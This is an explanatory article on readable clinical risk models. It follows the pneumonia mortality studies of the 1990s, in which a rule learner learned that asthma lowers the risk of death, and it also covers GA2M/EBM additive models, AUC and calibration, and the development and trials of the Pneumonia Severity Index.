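# Readable clinical risk models and the dangerous rules found in them before use

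## What is a clinical risk model, and when can a person read one?

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results, into a probability of an outcome such as death. Doctors use the probability to help decide whom to admit, test or treat. Most of these models learn statistical patterns from the records of earlier patients, and those patterns sometimes don't hold for later patients. In the 1990s, for example, a research team found that a model for pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team could see this because the model consisted of written rules. Nobody can read how some other models work, so the same mistake could go unnoticed in them.

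### Hospital or home

Pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, accounts for more than 100,000 hospital admissions a year in the UK, and about 10% of those patients die in hospital. Once a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, they must choose whether to send the patient home with antibiotics, admit them to a ward, or admit them to intensive care (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*). Most patients prefer home treatment, which also avoids the infections that patients catch in hospital. *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia* reports that inpatient care can cost up to 25 times as much as home treatment, but that patients who start treatment at home and then need a hospital bed may die more often.

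Pneumonia guidelines tell doctors to combine their own judgement with a severity score. British guidelines recommend CURB-65, which checks for five risk factors: new confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. American guidelines prefer the Pneumonia Severity Index, which uses twenty facts about the patient to assign one of five risk classes. *Impact of prior outpatient antibiotic use on mortality for community acquired pneumonia* reports that, among the patients the index was based on, 30-day mortality ranged from 0.1% in the lowest class to 27% in the highest. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* summarises the accompanying advice, which is to treat patients in the two lowest classes at home and to give those in the third a short stay or a period of observation.

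Both scores are small risk models with a weakness that larger models share. They estimate the chance of dying within 30 days, but the doctor needs to know what Hatton and colleagues describe as the patient's potential to benefit from inpatient care, set against the potential for harm. The risk of death and the potential to benefit usually go together, but they can differ when a group of patients does well because of the care it gets.

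### Training and testing

To build a larger model, a team collects records of past patients. Each record holds the patient's features (such as age, heart rate and whether they have diabetes) and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its probabilities closely fit the recorded outcomes. The program uses no medical knowledge except what the team builds in, for instance by choosing the features.

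A model can fit chance patterns in its training records, so a close fit to those records is weak evidence that it will predict well for new patients. Teams therefore hold some records back and test the model on those. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each. The team trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

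The most common test result is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that, for a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher probability of death to the one who died. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, so there were nearly 200,000 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. The model's AUC was 0.91, which means it ranked about 91% of those pairs correctly.

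A model can look better on its training data than it really is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* by predicting deaths after injury from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. With all 20,207 patients, the AUC was 0.815. When they trained on small samples and measured the AUC on those same samples, it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

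The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. A second check, calibration, compares the predicted probabilities with what happens. If a model that predicts death is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death after a heart attack on new patients. The model had an AUC of 0.81, but its predicted risks were too high for patients above 20%. They thought it might still be useful, because the decisions in question would depend on risks of 5 to 10%, where the model was accurate.

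A model's usefulness depends on the risk threshold at which a doctor acts, and that threshold depends on which error is worse. For the ovarian tumours, a common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The AUC cannot determine which trade-off is acceptable for either tumours or pneumonia.

Held-out testing has another limit that is important for the asthma rule. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a randomly split dataset independent, because both come from the same source. If the hospitals treated some group of patients unusually, the records in both parts will reflect that, and a model that has learned the resulting pattern will score better on the test.

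### Models a person can read

A glass-box model is one whose entire workings a person can read directly. As a practical criterion, Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) require in *DNAMite* that a set of simple plots describe the model completely. Others also count models written in words. The simplest of these is the rule list, a series of if-then statements that the reader follows from the top until one applies.

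*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) gives a short rule list for predicting survival on the Titanic. If the passenger was an adult male, the chance of survival was 21%. Otherwise, it was 44% in third class, 96% in first class, and 88% for everyone else. The reader can see every rule but has to keep their order in mind. The 44%, for example, applies only to women and children in third class and would be badly wrong for third class as a whole. The same method, applied to 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, produced a list for predicting strokes that was more accurate than the points score in clinical use.

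Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each feature a single weight. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is a risk score, or log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. The model uses this scale because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. A reader sees one weight per feature, and a negative weight means lower risk. But every effect has to be a straight line on this scale. An extra year of age adds as much to the score at 30 as at 80, and a low temperature and a high one cannot both raise the risk. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, medical experts worked around this by dividing age into ten ranges by hand, each with its own weight.

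A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight lines with curves:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fj(xj)

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the outcome, 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not.
- E[y] is the expected value of y for a patient with the given features. For an outcome that is either 1 or 0, this is simply the probability of death, p.
- g is the link function, which carries the probability over to the scale where the adding happens. Here g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the risk score.
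- b0 is the baseline, the same for every patient.
- xj is the patient's value for feature number j, such as an age of 86.
- fj is the risk curve for that feature, and fj(xj) is the height of the curve at the patient's value.
- Σ means that the model adds up these heights over all the features.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every fj is a straight line. In general, a risk curve can bend, jump or stay flat. The reader sees it as a graph with the feature along the bottom and the risk score up the side.

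Some effects depend on two features at once. Cancer, say, might add more risk at 20 than at 80, and no pair of separate curves can express that. The GA2M, a GAM with a limited number of pairs, adds a second sum:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Each fij takes the values of two features, i and j, and returns one contribution to the score. A heat map can show this function, with one feature along each side and colour showing the size of the contribution. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, far too many to inspect, and the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues kept ten. It therefore had 56 terms, 46 curves and ten heat maps. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the widely used open-source version of the GA2M, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), in *InterpretML*. After training, each EBM term works as a lookup table. The program looks up the number for the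 patient's value and adds it to the rest.

Van Ness and colleagues explain that raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 changes no prediction, so the same model could have many different sets of graphs. To make the graphs comparable, modelers usually subtract each curve's average over the training patients and add it to b0. Zero on any graph then means average risk as far as that feature goes, and a reader can interpret the sign of a term without looking at the others.

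### A worked example

This simple example uses the risk curves of Caruana and colleagues. In their records, 10.86% of the pneumonia patients died. The example rounds this to a probability of 0.1, which corresponds to a risk score of ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197. The age curve adds 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, and the example uses exactly 1. All other terms are zero. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts a score back into a probability.

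| Step | Added to the score | Total score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.0 | −0.847 | 30.0% |

The fever adds the same amount to every patient's score, unless a pair term involves it, but its effect on the probability of death depends on the probability without it. It raises this patient's probability from 13.6% to 30.0%, but would raise an average patient's from 10% to only about 23%. Each one-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of death (the probability of death divided by the probability of survival) by about 2.7, whatever the starting probability.

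A doctor who doubts the 30% can see where it came from and dispute a particular part of it. This is only partly true of very large models. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms, too many graphs for anyone to study. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that contributed most to the patient's risk. Those terms explain a good part of the three predictions, but a dangerous rule about a rare condition could easily be among the thousands of terms left unread.

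### Black-box models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are black boxes of the first kind. Someone with full access to a neural network can print every number in it, but no single number represents asthma's effect on the predicted risk. The effect is spread over thousands of multiplications and may differ from one patient to the next.

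Software can produce explanations for such a model after the fact, typically by fitting a second, simpler model to its predictions. Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary. They can also cite the wrong features. An explanation of a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record might cite race, which is correlated with both, even if the program never uses it. A dangerous rule may therefore be in the model but missing from the explanation, or in the explanation but absent from the model.

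Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful features, as most clinical records do. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, expect simple models to lose accuracy where the true relationships are complex, as in images. Both allow that the answer depends on the data, so they disagree less than it first appears. Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with two kinds of black-box tree model, random forests and boosted trees, on five tables of data and found it about as accurate. One of the five, on heart disease, had only 303 patients, so the small differences found there are weak evidence.

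### Prediction and cause

A person can read a glass-box model to see what it will predict for any patient and which terms produce the prediction. Rudin distinguishes this knowledge about the model from an explanation of how the world works. The two are easy to confuse because a graph that rises with age looks like a statement about ageing.

Van Ness and colleagues give an example of a feature that can predict death without causing it. In hospital records, a visit from a priest can be highly correlated with death. A model that uses such visits may predict well, and its graph will correctly show a higher risk score for patients who had one, but preventing the visits would not save lives. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, still advise against ruling out a predictor merely because it has no causal link to the outcome, though they add that such predictors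 may work less well in other settings.

The curves also depend on one another. Caruana and colleagues note that if a team added or removed features and retrained the model, the curves of any remaining features correlated with those would change. A risk curve shows what a feature adds given everything else in the model, and it can reflect the effect of something nobody recorded, including the treatment a patient received.

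The model estimates a patient's risk of death under the care that similar patients usually received. A doctor choosing between hospital and home needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, and no graph of the model shows whether the two risks are the same.

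## What did the pneumonia study of the 1990s do and find?

The Cost-Effective Health Care project, based at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its members were machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, and clinicians from a larger study of pneumonia care, the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT). *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the tool the group had in mind, which a doctor would consult when unsure about sending a patient home. Ideally, it would need only a few facts about the patient, and the doctor could do the calculation on paper.

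### The hospital records

The group took its data from the 1989 MedisGroups database, which a company had compiled mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how ill their patients were. The database covered patients who left 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) included adults with a main diagnosis of pneumonia who had come from home or a nursing home. It excluded patients with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week, which left the 14,199 patients whose records Caruana and colleagues reused in 2015. Clinical experts chose the 46 features, including asthma, from more than 250 recorded findings because they knew or suspected that each was associated with death.

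The company had collected these records for another purpose, so they fit the study imperfectly. Every patient had been admitted to hospital, so there were no outcomes for people treated at home. For each test or measurement, the database held the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital, which a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient might not yet have. It also stored both normal and missing values as zero, so a patient coded as free of asthma may have had asthma that the doctor didn't record. The group counted everyone who left hospital alive as a survivor, even someone who died the next day.

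### Eight methods with similar error rates

Cooper and colleagues trained eight kinds of model and tested them on the same 4,352 held-back patients that Caruana and colleagues later used. The models included logistic regression, a neural network, a rule learner and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a patient's risk from the death rate among the 400 most similar patients in the training records. Three others were based on networks of probabilities, and the last was a decision tree with a logistic regression at each branch.

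The group compared the models by how many patients each could identify as safe and how many of those would die, rather than by AUC. If a model ranks the 4,352 test patients by risk and predicts that the safest 30%, about 1,300 people, will survive, its error rate is the share of those 1,300 who died. For all eight models, this rate was below 1.5%, or fewer than 20 deaths. The group repeated the calculation for fractions from 10% to 60%, and at each one the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

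Most of these differences were too small to show which method was better. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to distinguish logistic regression reliably from any of the other methods. The comparison also slightly favoured logistic regression, because an earlier team had chosen its candidate features using all 14,199 patients, including the test patients. Two other models reused the same features. The neural network, however, did consistently better than the nearest-neighbour model when the group retrained both on many new random splits of the data. Its average error rate was lower at every fraction; at 30%, it was 0.9%, against 1.5% for nearest neighbours.

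The models differed much more in size. The smallest used nine features and ten numbers, and the group had already made a trial version of it on paper. The neural network used all 46 features and about 600 numbers. Cooper and colleagues called such networks an effective black box and considered this both a strength and a weakness. They wrote that it was hard to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

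### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could read. One of its published rules predicts survival if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5. Another predicts death if the systolic blood pressure is below 60. The program searched for such rules and kept those that were accurate enough on the training patients and applied to at least one patient whom the earlier rules had missed. The group ran it four times with different accuracy standards and pooled the results, which gave 738 rules.

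A second program then chose a subset of the 738. It did this by putting a price on each kind of mistake. Calling a patient low risk who then died cost more than calling a patient high risk who then survived, and the group varied the ratio between the two costs from 1 to 80. Each ratio led to a different set of rules. The six sets that Cooper and colleagues compared with the other methods had between 90 and 427 rules each. Ambrosino and colleagues reported the test results for seventeen ratios, including these four:

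| Cost ratio | Patients called low risk | Share of all test patients | Deaths among them | Death rate among them | All predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 98.9% | 422 | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 67.2% | 88 | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 34.9% | 15 | 1.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 6.6% | 1 | 0.3% | 16.9% |

When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the rules were right about 90% of the time, but only because they called almost everyone low risk and most patients survive. Such rules would be useless for deciding whom to admit. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients called low risk, which the rules reached when a missed death was weighted 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. More than half of all predictions were then wrong, nearly always because a patient called high risk had survived.

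These rule sets are harder to read than the Titanic rule list, where the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Here, every rule that applies to a patient votes for high or low risk, weighted by how well the rule did in training, and the larger total determines the prediction. If no rule applies or the vote is tied, the patient is classified as high risk. A reader can therefore see which prediction a single rule supports, but can't tell from that rule alone how a patient will be classified. If one rule voted low risk for asthmatic patients, others about their blood pressure or age could still outvote it.

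### The asthma rule

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported that the rule learner, on one of the project's pneumonia datasets, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Richard Caruana had worked on the original project and co-authored its 1997 paper. Caruana (2017) added in a talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the researchers found the rule one night and took it to the doctors at the next project meeting.

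The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real because asthmatic patients got more intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. According to the 2015 account, asthmatic patients with pneumonia were usually admitted straight to intensive care. According to the more tentative 2017 account, they were probably admitted to hospital at once and "possibly even" to intensive care, and they probably also noticed trouble with their breathing earlier and sought help sooner. The explanation was an informed guess by doctors who had been shown a surprising result, and the later account makes that clearer. Admission to intensive care was not among the 46 features, so the models could not have been used to confirm the explanation.

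Whatever its exact cause, the rule was dangerous because the group hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would help doctors decide which patients to admit. If the model had rated asthmatic patients as low risk, doctors might have sent them home without the care that had kept their death rate down.

The group then had to decide what to do about the neural network, which was the most accurate model according to Caruana. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had almost certainly picked it up from the same records. The group could have checked this by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. Caruana and colleagues say that asthma was not the deciding problem, because the group could have corrected the network for it, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. The group was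 more worried about similar patterns that it didn't know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Nobody could look through the network for such patterns, and a check like the one for asthma works only for a feature that somebody already suspects.

So the group rejected the network for use on patients and continued only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues report that logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. But in that model the pattern was a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

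### What the early papers show

Ambrosino and colleagues in 1995 and Cooper and colleagues in 1997 both listed asthma among the features available to the models, but neither group printed the rule about it. They quoted only the rules about age and oxygen and about blood pressure, and didn't report how many asthmatic patients the rule sets would have classified as low risk. The wording of the asthma rule, the meeting with the doctors and the decision about the network come from later accounts by someone who took part.

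There are still good reasons to believe the central claim. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 learned the same pattern from the same 14,199 records, so a rule learner could have found it there too. The concern about networks that nobody can inspect or correct also appears in the 1997 paper, so Caruana did not add it in hindsight. The least certain part is how much harm the rule would have done. With hundreds of rules voting, it may have changed the result for many asthmatic patients or only a few.

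The early papers are much more explicit about the weakness in the data that made the rule dangerous. Cooper and colleagues wrote that anyone using their models would have to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues stated the same assumption. They also named their two groups "low risk" and "high risk", instead of "treat at home" and "admit", because a model trained only on hospital patients can predict only deaths in hospital.

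If the doctors' explanation is right, this assumption fails for patients with asthma. The group had therefore identified the general problem in print by 1995, but they needed the rule to find out which patients it affected.

Cooper and colleagues wrote that the ideal way to get better data would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but that this would be unethical because some very ill people would be sent home and fare worse than they would have in hospital. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that some had access to the model and others did not, and comparing how the two groups' patients did. They also planned to use a new set of records that included patients treated at home.

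### The second dataset

Those records came from the PORT study, which enrolled 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994. Some were treated in hospital and others at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained eleven models on 1,601 of the patients and tested the models on the other 686.

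The 2005 models also predicted a different outcome from the 1997 models. A "dire outcome" could be death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care because of respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and 45 of them survived. This definition removes part of the asthma problem. If an asthmatic patient's breathing failed and intensive care saved them, they would have counted as a survivor in the data for the 1997 models but as a dire outcome in the data for the 2005 models. A patient whom doctors put in intensive care as a precaution, and who did well there, would still have looked safe.

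The most accurate model was an average of ten neural networks. Each network learned to predict dire outcomes and several other things, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, because learning these related tasks can help a network recognise serious illness. The model's AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues were referring to these figures in 2015 when they said that neural networks had beaten logistic regression by a "wide margin" on one dataset. They put the network's lead at only about 0.02 on the 14,199 MedisGroups patients.

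The wide margin looks less impressive beside the results for smaller training sets:

| Model | AUC with 400 training patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression got worse when it had the most data, which suggests that something went wrong with that model. It contained 102 variables, which is many for 1,601 patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables was at fault. They had also used somewhat different software settings for the 1,200 patients and for the full set. The networks led logistic regression by 0.038 with 1,200 patients and by 0.089 with the full set.

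The final version of the rule learner had 35 rules, and its AUC of 0.851 was not significantly different from that of the networks, which had about 15,000 weights each. A test on 686 patients can't rule out a real difference of 0.01 or 0.02. Still, on these records the group could have had a readable model, short enough to print on a page or two, and lost little or no accuracy.

Asthma is not among the 22 variables in those 35 rules or the 102 variables in the logistic regression, although one of the 22 counts the patient's other illnesses. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the MedisGroups records, and the negative weight that Caruana and colleagues mention must belong to a different regression. The neural networks received all 196 variables, including asthma and whether the patient had been in intensive care for asthma in the past year, but it is unknown how they used those two.

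### The case for the most accurate model

In 2005, Cooper and colleagues, who again included Caruana, estimated what would happen if doctors followed the neural networks' predictions. Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The networks would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Hospital admissions would have fallen from 59% of patients to 43%. Across the roughly 1.26 million pneumonia patients seen each year in US emergency departments, the reduction would have saved about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small improvements in prediction were very valuable and that researchers should look for the most accurate models possible.

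This estimate depends on the same kind of assumption as the earlier work. Of the 394 patients who would have been sent home based on the networks' predictions, 132 had been treated in hospital. The authors assumed that these patients would have done just as well at home, but said they didn't know. In 1997 the group had planned to use the PORT records to predict each patient's outcome separately for home and hospital. The 2005 networks did not do this. One of their extra tasks was to predict where a patient had been treated, but a doctor could not use them to estimate the risk of sending a given patient home.

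The 2005 paper does not discuss the asthma rule or the danger of using a model that nobody could read. This omission is awkward for the later story but doesn't contradict it. The group's earlier decision had been against using a network on real patients. In 2005 it argued for building more accurate networks, but it called its results preliminary and wanted experiments before anyone relied on them. The paper does show that the asthma rule had not persuaded the group to give up on black-box models.

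### The model that reached patients

In the slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) summed up the outcome as "we used logistic regression instead". The logistic regression model for pneumonia that doctors came to use is the Pneumonia Severity Index. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived it from 14,199 hospital patients. Michael Fine also co-authored the 1995, 1997 and 2005 papers from the Pittsburgh project. Caruana likely had this index or a closely related model in mind, though the slides don't name it.

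The 14,199 patients were the same ones. *The Pneumonia Severity Index* (Aujesky and Fine, 2008), a review of the index's first ten years, gives their source as the 1989 MedisGroups database. Their death rate ranged from 0.4% in the lowest risk class to 31.1% in the highest. Both rates were somewhat lower among the 2,287 PORT patients, whom Fine's team used to check the index.

To use the index, a doctor first checks the patient's history and physical examination for eleven warning signs. A patient with none of them goes into the lowest-risk class without any laboratory tests. For everyone else, the doctor adds up points for twenty features, and the total places the patient in one of the other four classes. Five of the features are other illnesses: cancer, heart failure, stroke and related disease, kidney disease and liver disease.

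Neither asthma nor chronic lung disease is on the list, although both were among the 46 features in the MedisGroups records. The index avoids the dangerous rule because asthma can't lower a patient's score, but asthma can't raise the score either, even though the doctors saw it as a serious risk factor. A young asthmatic patient with none of the eleven signs would be in the lowest class, for which the advice is to treat at home. The other features could still reflect some of the effect of good hospital care, because every patient used to build the index had been in hospital.

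### Trials of the index

Unlike the neural networks, the index went through the kind of trial Cooper and colleagues had called for in 1997. Marrie and colleagues ran it in 19 Canadian emergency departments with 1,743 patients, and randomised whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Some hospitals adopted a care plan that recommended home treatment for patients in the three lowest risk classes, while the others carried on as usual. According to Aujesky and Fine, 1,072 of the patients were in those classes. The hospitals with the plan treated 69% of their patients in those classes at home, compared with 51% at the other hospitals. Deaths, readmissions and quality of life did not differ significantly between the two groups.

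A smaller trial in Spain came closer to testing the assumption about patients at home. Researchers at two hospitals randomly assigned 224 patients in the second and third risk classes to home or hospital treatment. Cooper and colleagues had considered this experiment unethical for pneumonia patients in general, but it became acceptable once the index could be used to exclude the sickest patients. The two groups had similar rates of complications, readmission and death, and the patients treated at home were more satisfied. But deaths are rare in these classes, so a trial of 224 people could easily have missed a small increase. It also couldn't show whether home treatment was safe for a minority such as asthmatic patients, who might do worse even if the average stayed the same.

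Aujesky and Fine list five such studies, which together included almost 4,000 low-risk patients. Each found either that more patients were treated at home when doctors used the index or when it was promoted more actively, or that home treatment was about as safe as hospital treatment. None found more deaths. The least reassuring result came from one US hospital, where 9% of the patients treated at home later had to be admitted, compared with none before the index was introduced. Fine helped create the index and so was not a neutral reviewer, but the randomised trials are strong evidence that doctors can use it safely for most low-risk patients.

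In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited the Canadian trial to support their assumption that low-risk patients would do equally well at home. The trial gives their neural networks only limited support, because the model it tested ignores asthma and doctors were free to overrule it. A network that had learned to treat asthma as protective would have sent different patients home.

Doctors have always used the index with exceptions. Aujesky and Fine say that it is not meant for children, pregnant women or people with weakened immune systems, so it excludes the group that Caruana and colleagues used as their example of a hidden danger. They also warn that it can underestimate the risk to a patient who is obviously very ill. An otherwise healthy 25-year-old with a systolic blood pressure below 60 and a heart rate above 150 would be in the second-lowest risk class, but no sensible doctor would send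 that person home. Other patients may need a hospital bed because they can't keep tablets down or have nobody to look after them.

The index is still in use. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends home treatment for patients with up to 90 points and admission for those with more. It adds that many clinicians would admit any patient with low blood oxygen, whatever the score. Asthma is not among the exceptions that Aujesky and Fine list, so a doctor using the index has to remember to consider it separately.

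## What did an additive model find in the same records in 2015?

Eighteen years after the Pittsburgh group compared its eight models, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same 14,199 pneumonia records. The new model also assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed, and several of its other graphs had odd gaps or jumps. Some of these patterns probably came from how hospitals treated the patients. Others came from how the database stored the patients' results or how the program draws its curves.

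### How the program draws a curve

The fitting method comes from Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. It builds every risk curve out of small decision trees, each of which looks at a single feature. A tree for age, for instance, might cut the range at 67 and give one number to everyone younger and another to everyone older. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the program works like this:

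1. It sets every curve to zero, so all patients start with the same probability of death.
2. It calculates each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the current probability. If the probability is 10%, a patient who died has a residual of 0.9 and a patient who survived has one of −0.1.
3. It fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's curve. This fraction is the learning rate.
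4. It updates the probabilities and residuals and moves on to the next feature, until it has visited them all.
5. It returns to the first feature and repeats the cycle until the predictions stop improving on patients it has set aside.
6. For each feature, it adds up all the trees. The sum is the risk curve.

To see how a curve takes shape, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients died, including 5 of the 100 who had asthma. At the start, every patient has a predicted probability of death of 10%, which amounts to 10 deaths among the asthmatic patients, 5 too many. To get the tree's number for these patients, the program divides the sum of their residuals (−5) by the sum of p(1 − p), which is 100 × 0.09 = 9, and gets −0.56. With a learning rate of 0.015, it lowers the asthma curve by only 0.008 on this visit. It lowers the curve again on later visits, by less and less as the prediction approaches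 the recorded 5%. If asthma were the only feature, its curve would settle at −0.75 for asthmatic patients, which takes a probability of 10% down to 5%, whatever the reason fewer of them died.

The program takes small steps because features overlap. Asthma and wheezing often occur together, and if the program took full steps, it would attribute a pattern that both could explain entirely to whichever feature came first. Nori and colleagues say that with a very low learning rate the order of the features does not matter. Learning this slowly requires many cycles. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to ground movement in earthquakes, gives 5,000 as a typical number.

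Ordinary boosted trees also learn from residuals in small steps. But *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that, when building each tree, the algorithm searches all the features for the most useful one to split on. One tree can then combine several features, so nobody can sort thousands of such trees into one graph per feature.

### Steps and smooth curves

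Statisticians traditionally fit GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. In 2012, Lou and colleagues compared splines with trees on eleven real datasets, with subjects ranging from spam emails to the strength of concrete. The best tree-based GAMs had about 5% less error on average. Trees with two to four end points did best, and larger ones tended to fit noise. Random forests were even more accurate on most of the datasets because, unlike a plain GAM, they can combine features.

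The 2012 paper argues that splines smooth away real jumps, such as those that occur when water freezes or when people use fixed thresholds to decide on loans, school admissions or medical procedures. In hospital records, if doctors start a treatment whenever a test result passes a certain value, the death rate may change abruptly at that value, and trees can show the change. Trees can also produce jumps by chance. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline model captured the broad trends for age, blood acidity and temperature but missed detail, and that its accuracy was closer to logistic regression's than to the GA2M's.

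### Error bars

To show which details might be due to chance, the 2015 team used bagging: they fitted the model 100 times, each time on a different random sample of the training patients, and averaged the results. The graphs show the average curve with an error bar at each value, extending one standard deviation (a measure of the spread among the 100 versions) in either direction.

The team called these "pseudo-errorbars". It chose the standard deviation over the narrower standard error of the mean because bagging is known to understate the uncertainty of complex models. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe error bars of this kind as only heuristically justified. They propose averaging the trees instead of adding them up, which let them prove how the curves vary from one dataset to another and calculate confidence intervals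 from that.

Better intervals would still measure only the uncertainty due to chance. All 100 samples came from the same hospitals, so they share any pattern those hospitals' care produced, just as the training and test patients do. A narrow error bar means that a pattern is in the records, but the pattern might not hold for patients who got different care.

### Choosing ten pairs out of 1,035

Once the single-feature curves are finished, the program looks for pairs of features that interact. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced this stage. The program keeps the curves fixed and works on the residuals, the variation the curves don't account for. Fitting a full heat map for each of the 1,035 possible pairs would take too long, so the program first ranks the pairs with a quick test called FAST.

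For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each feature, which divides the patients into four groups. With age and cancer, the groups might be young and old patients with and without cancer. FAST tries every possible position for the cuts, predicting the average residual in each group, and records how much the best position reduces the squared error. The program then fits heat maps for the pairs with the largest reductions. Caruana and colleagues set the number of pairs at ten by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

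The pairs make additive models considerably more accurate. In the 2013 study, which used ten datasets, adding them cut a GAM's error on average by 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests had 17% and 21% less error than the GAM, so the GA2M was nearly as accurate as they were.

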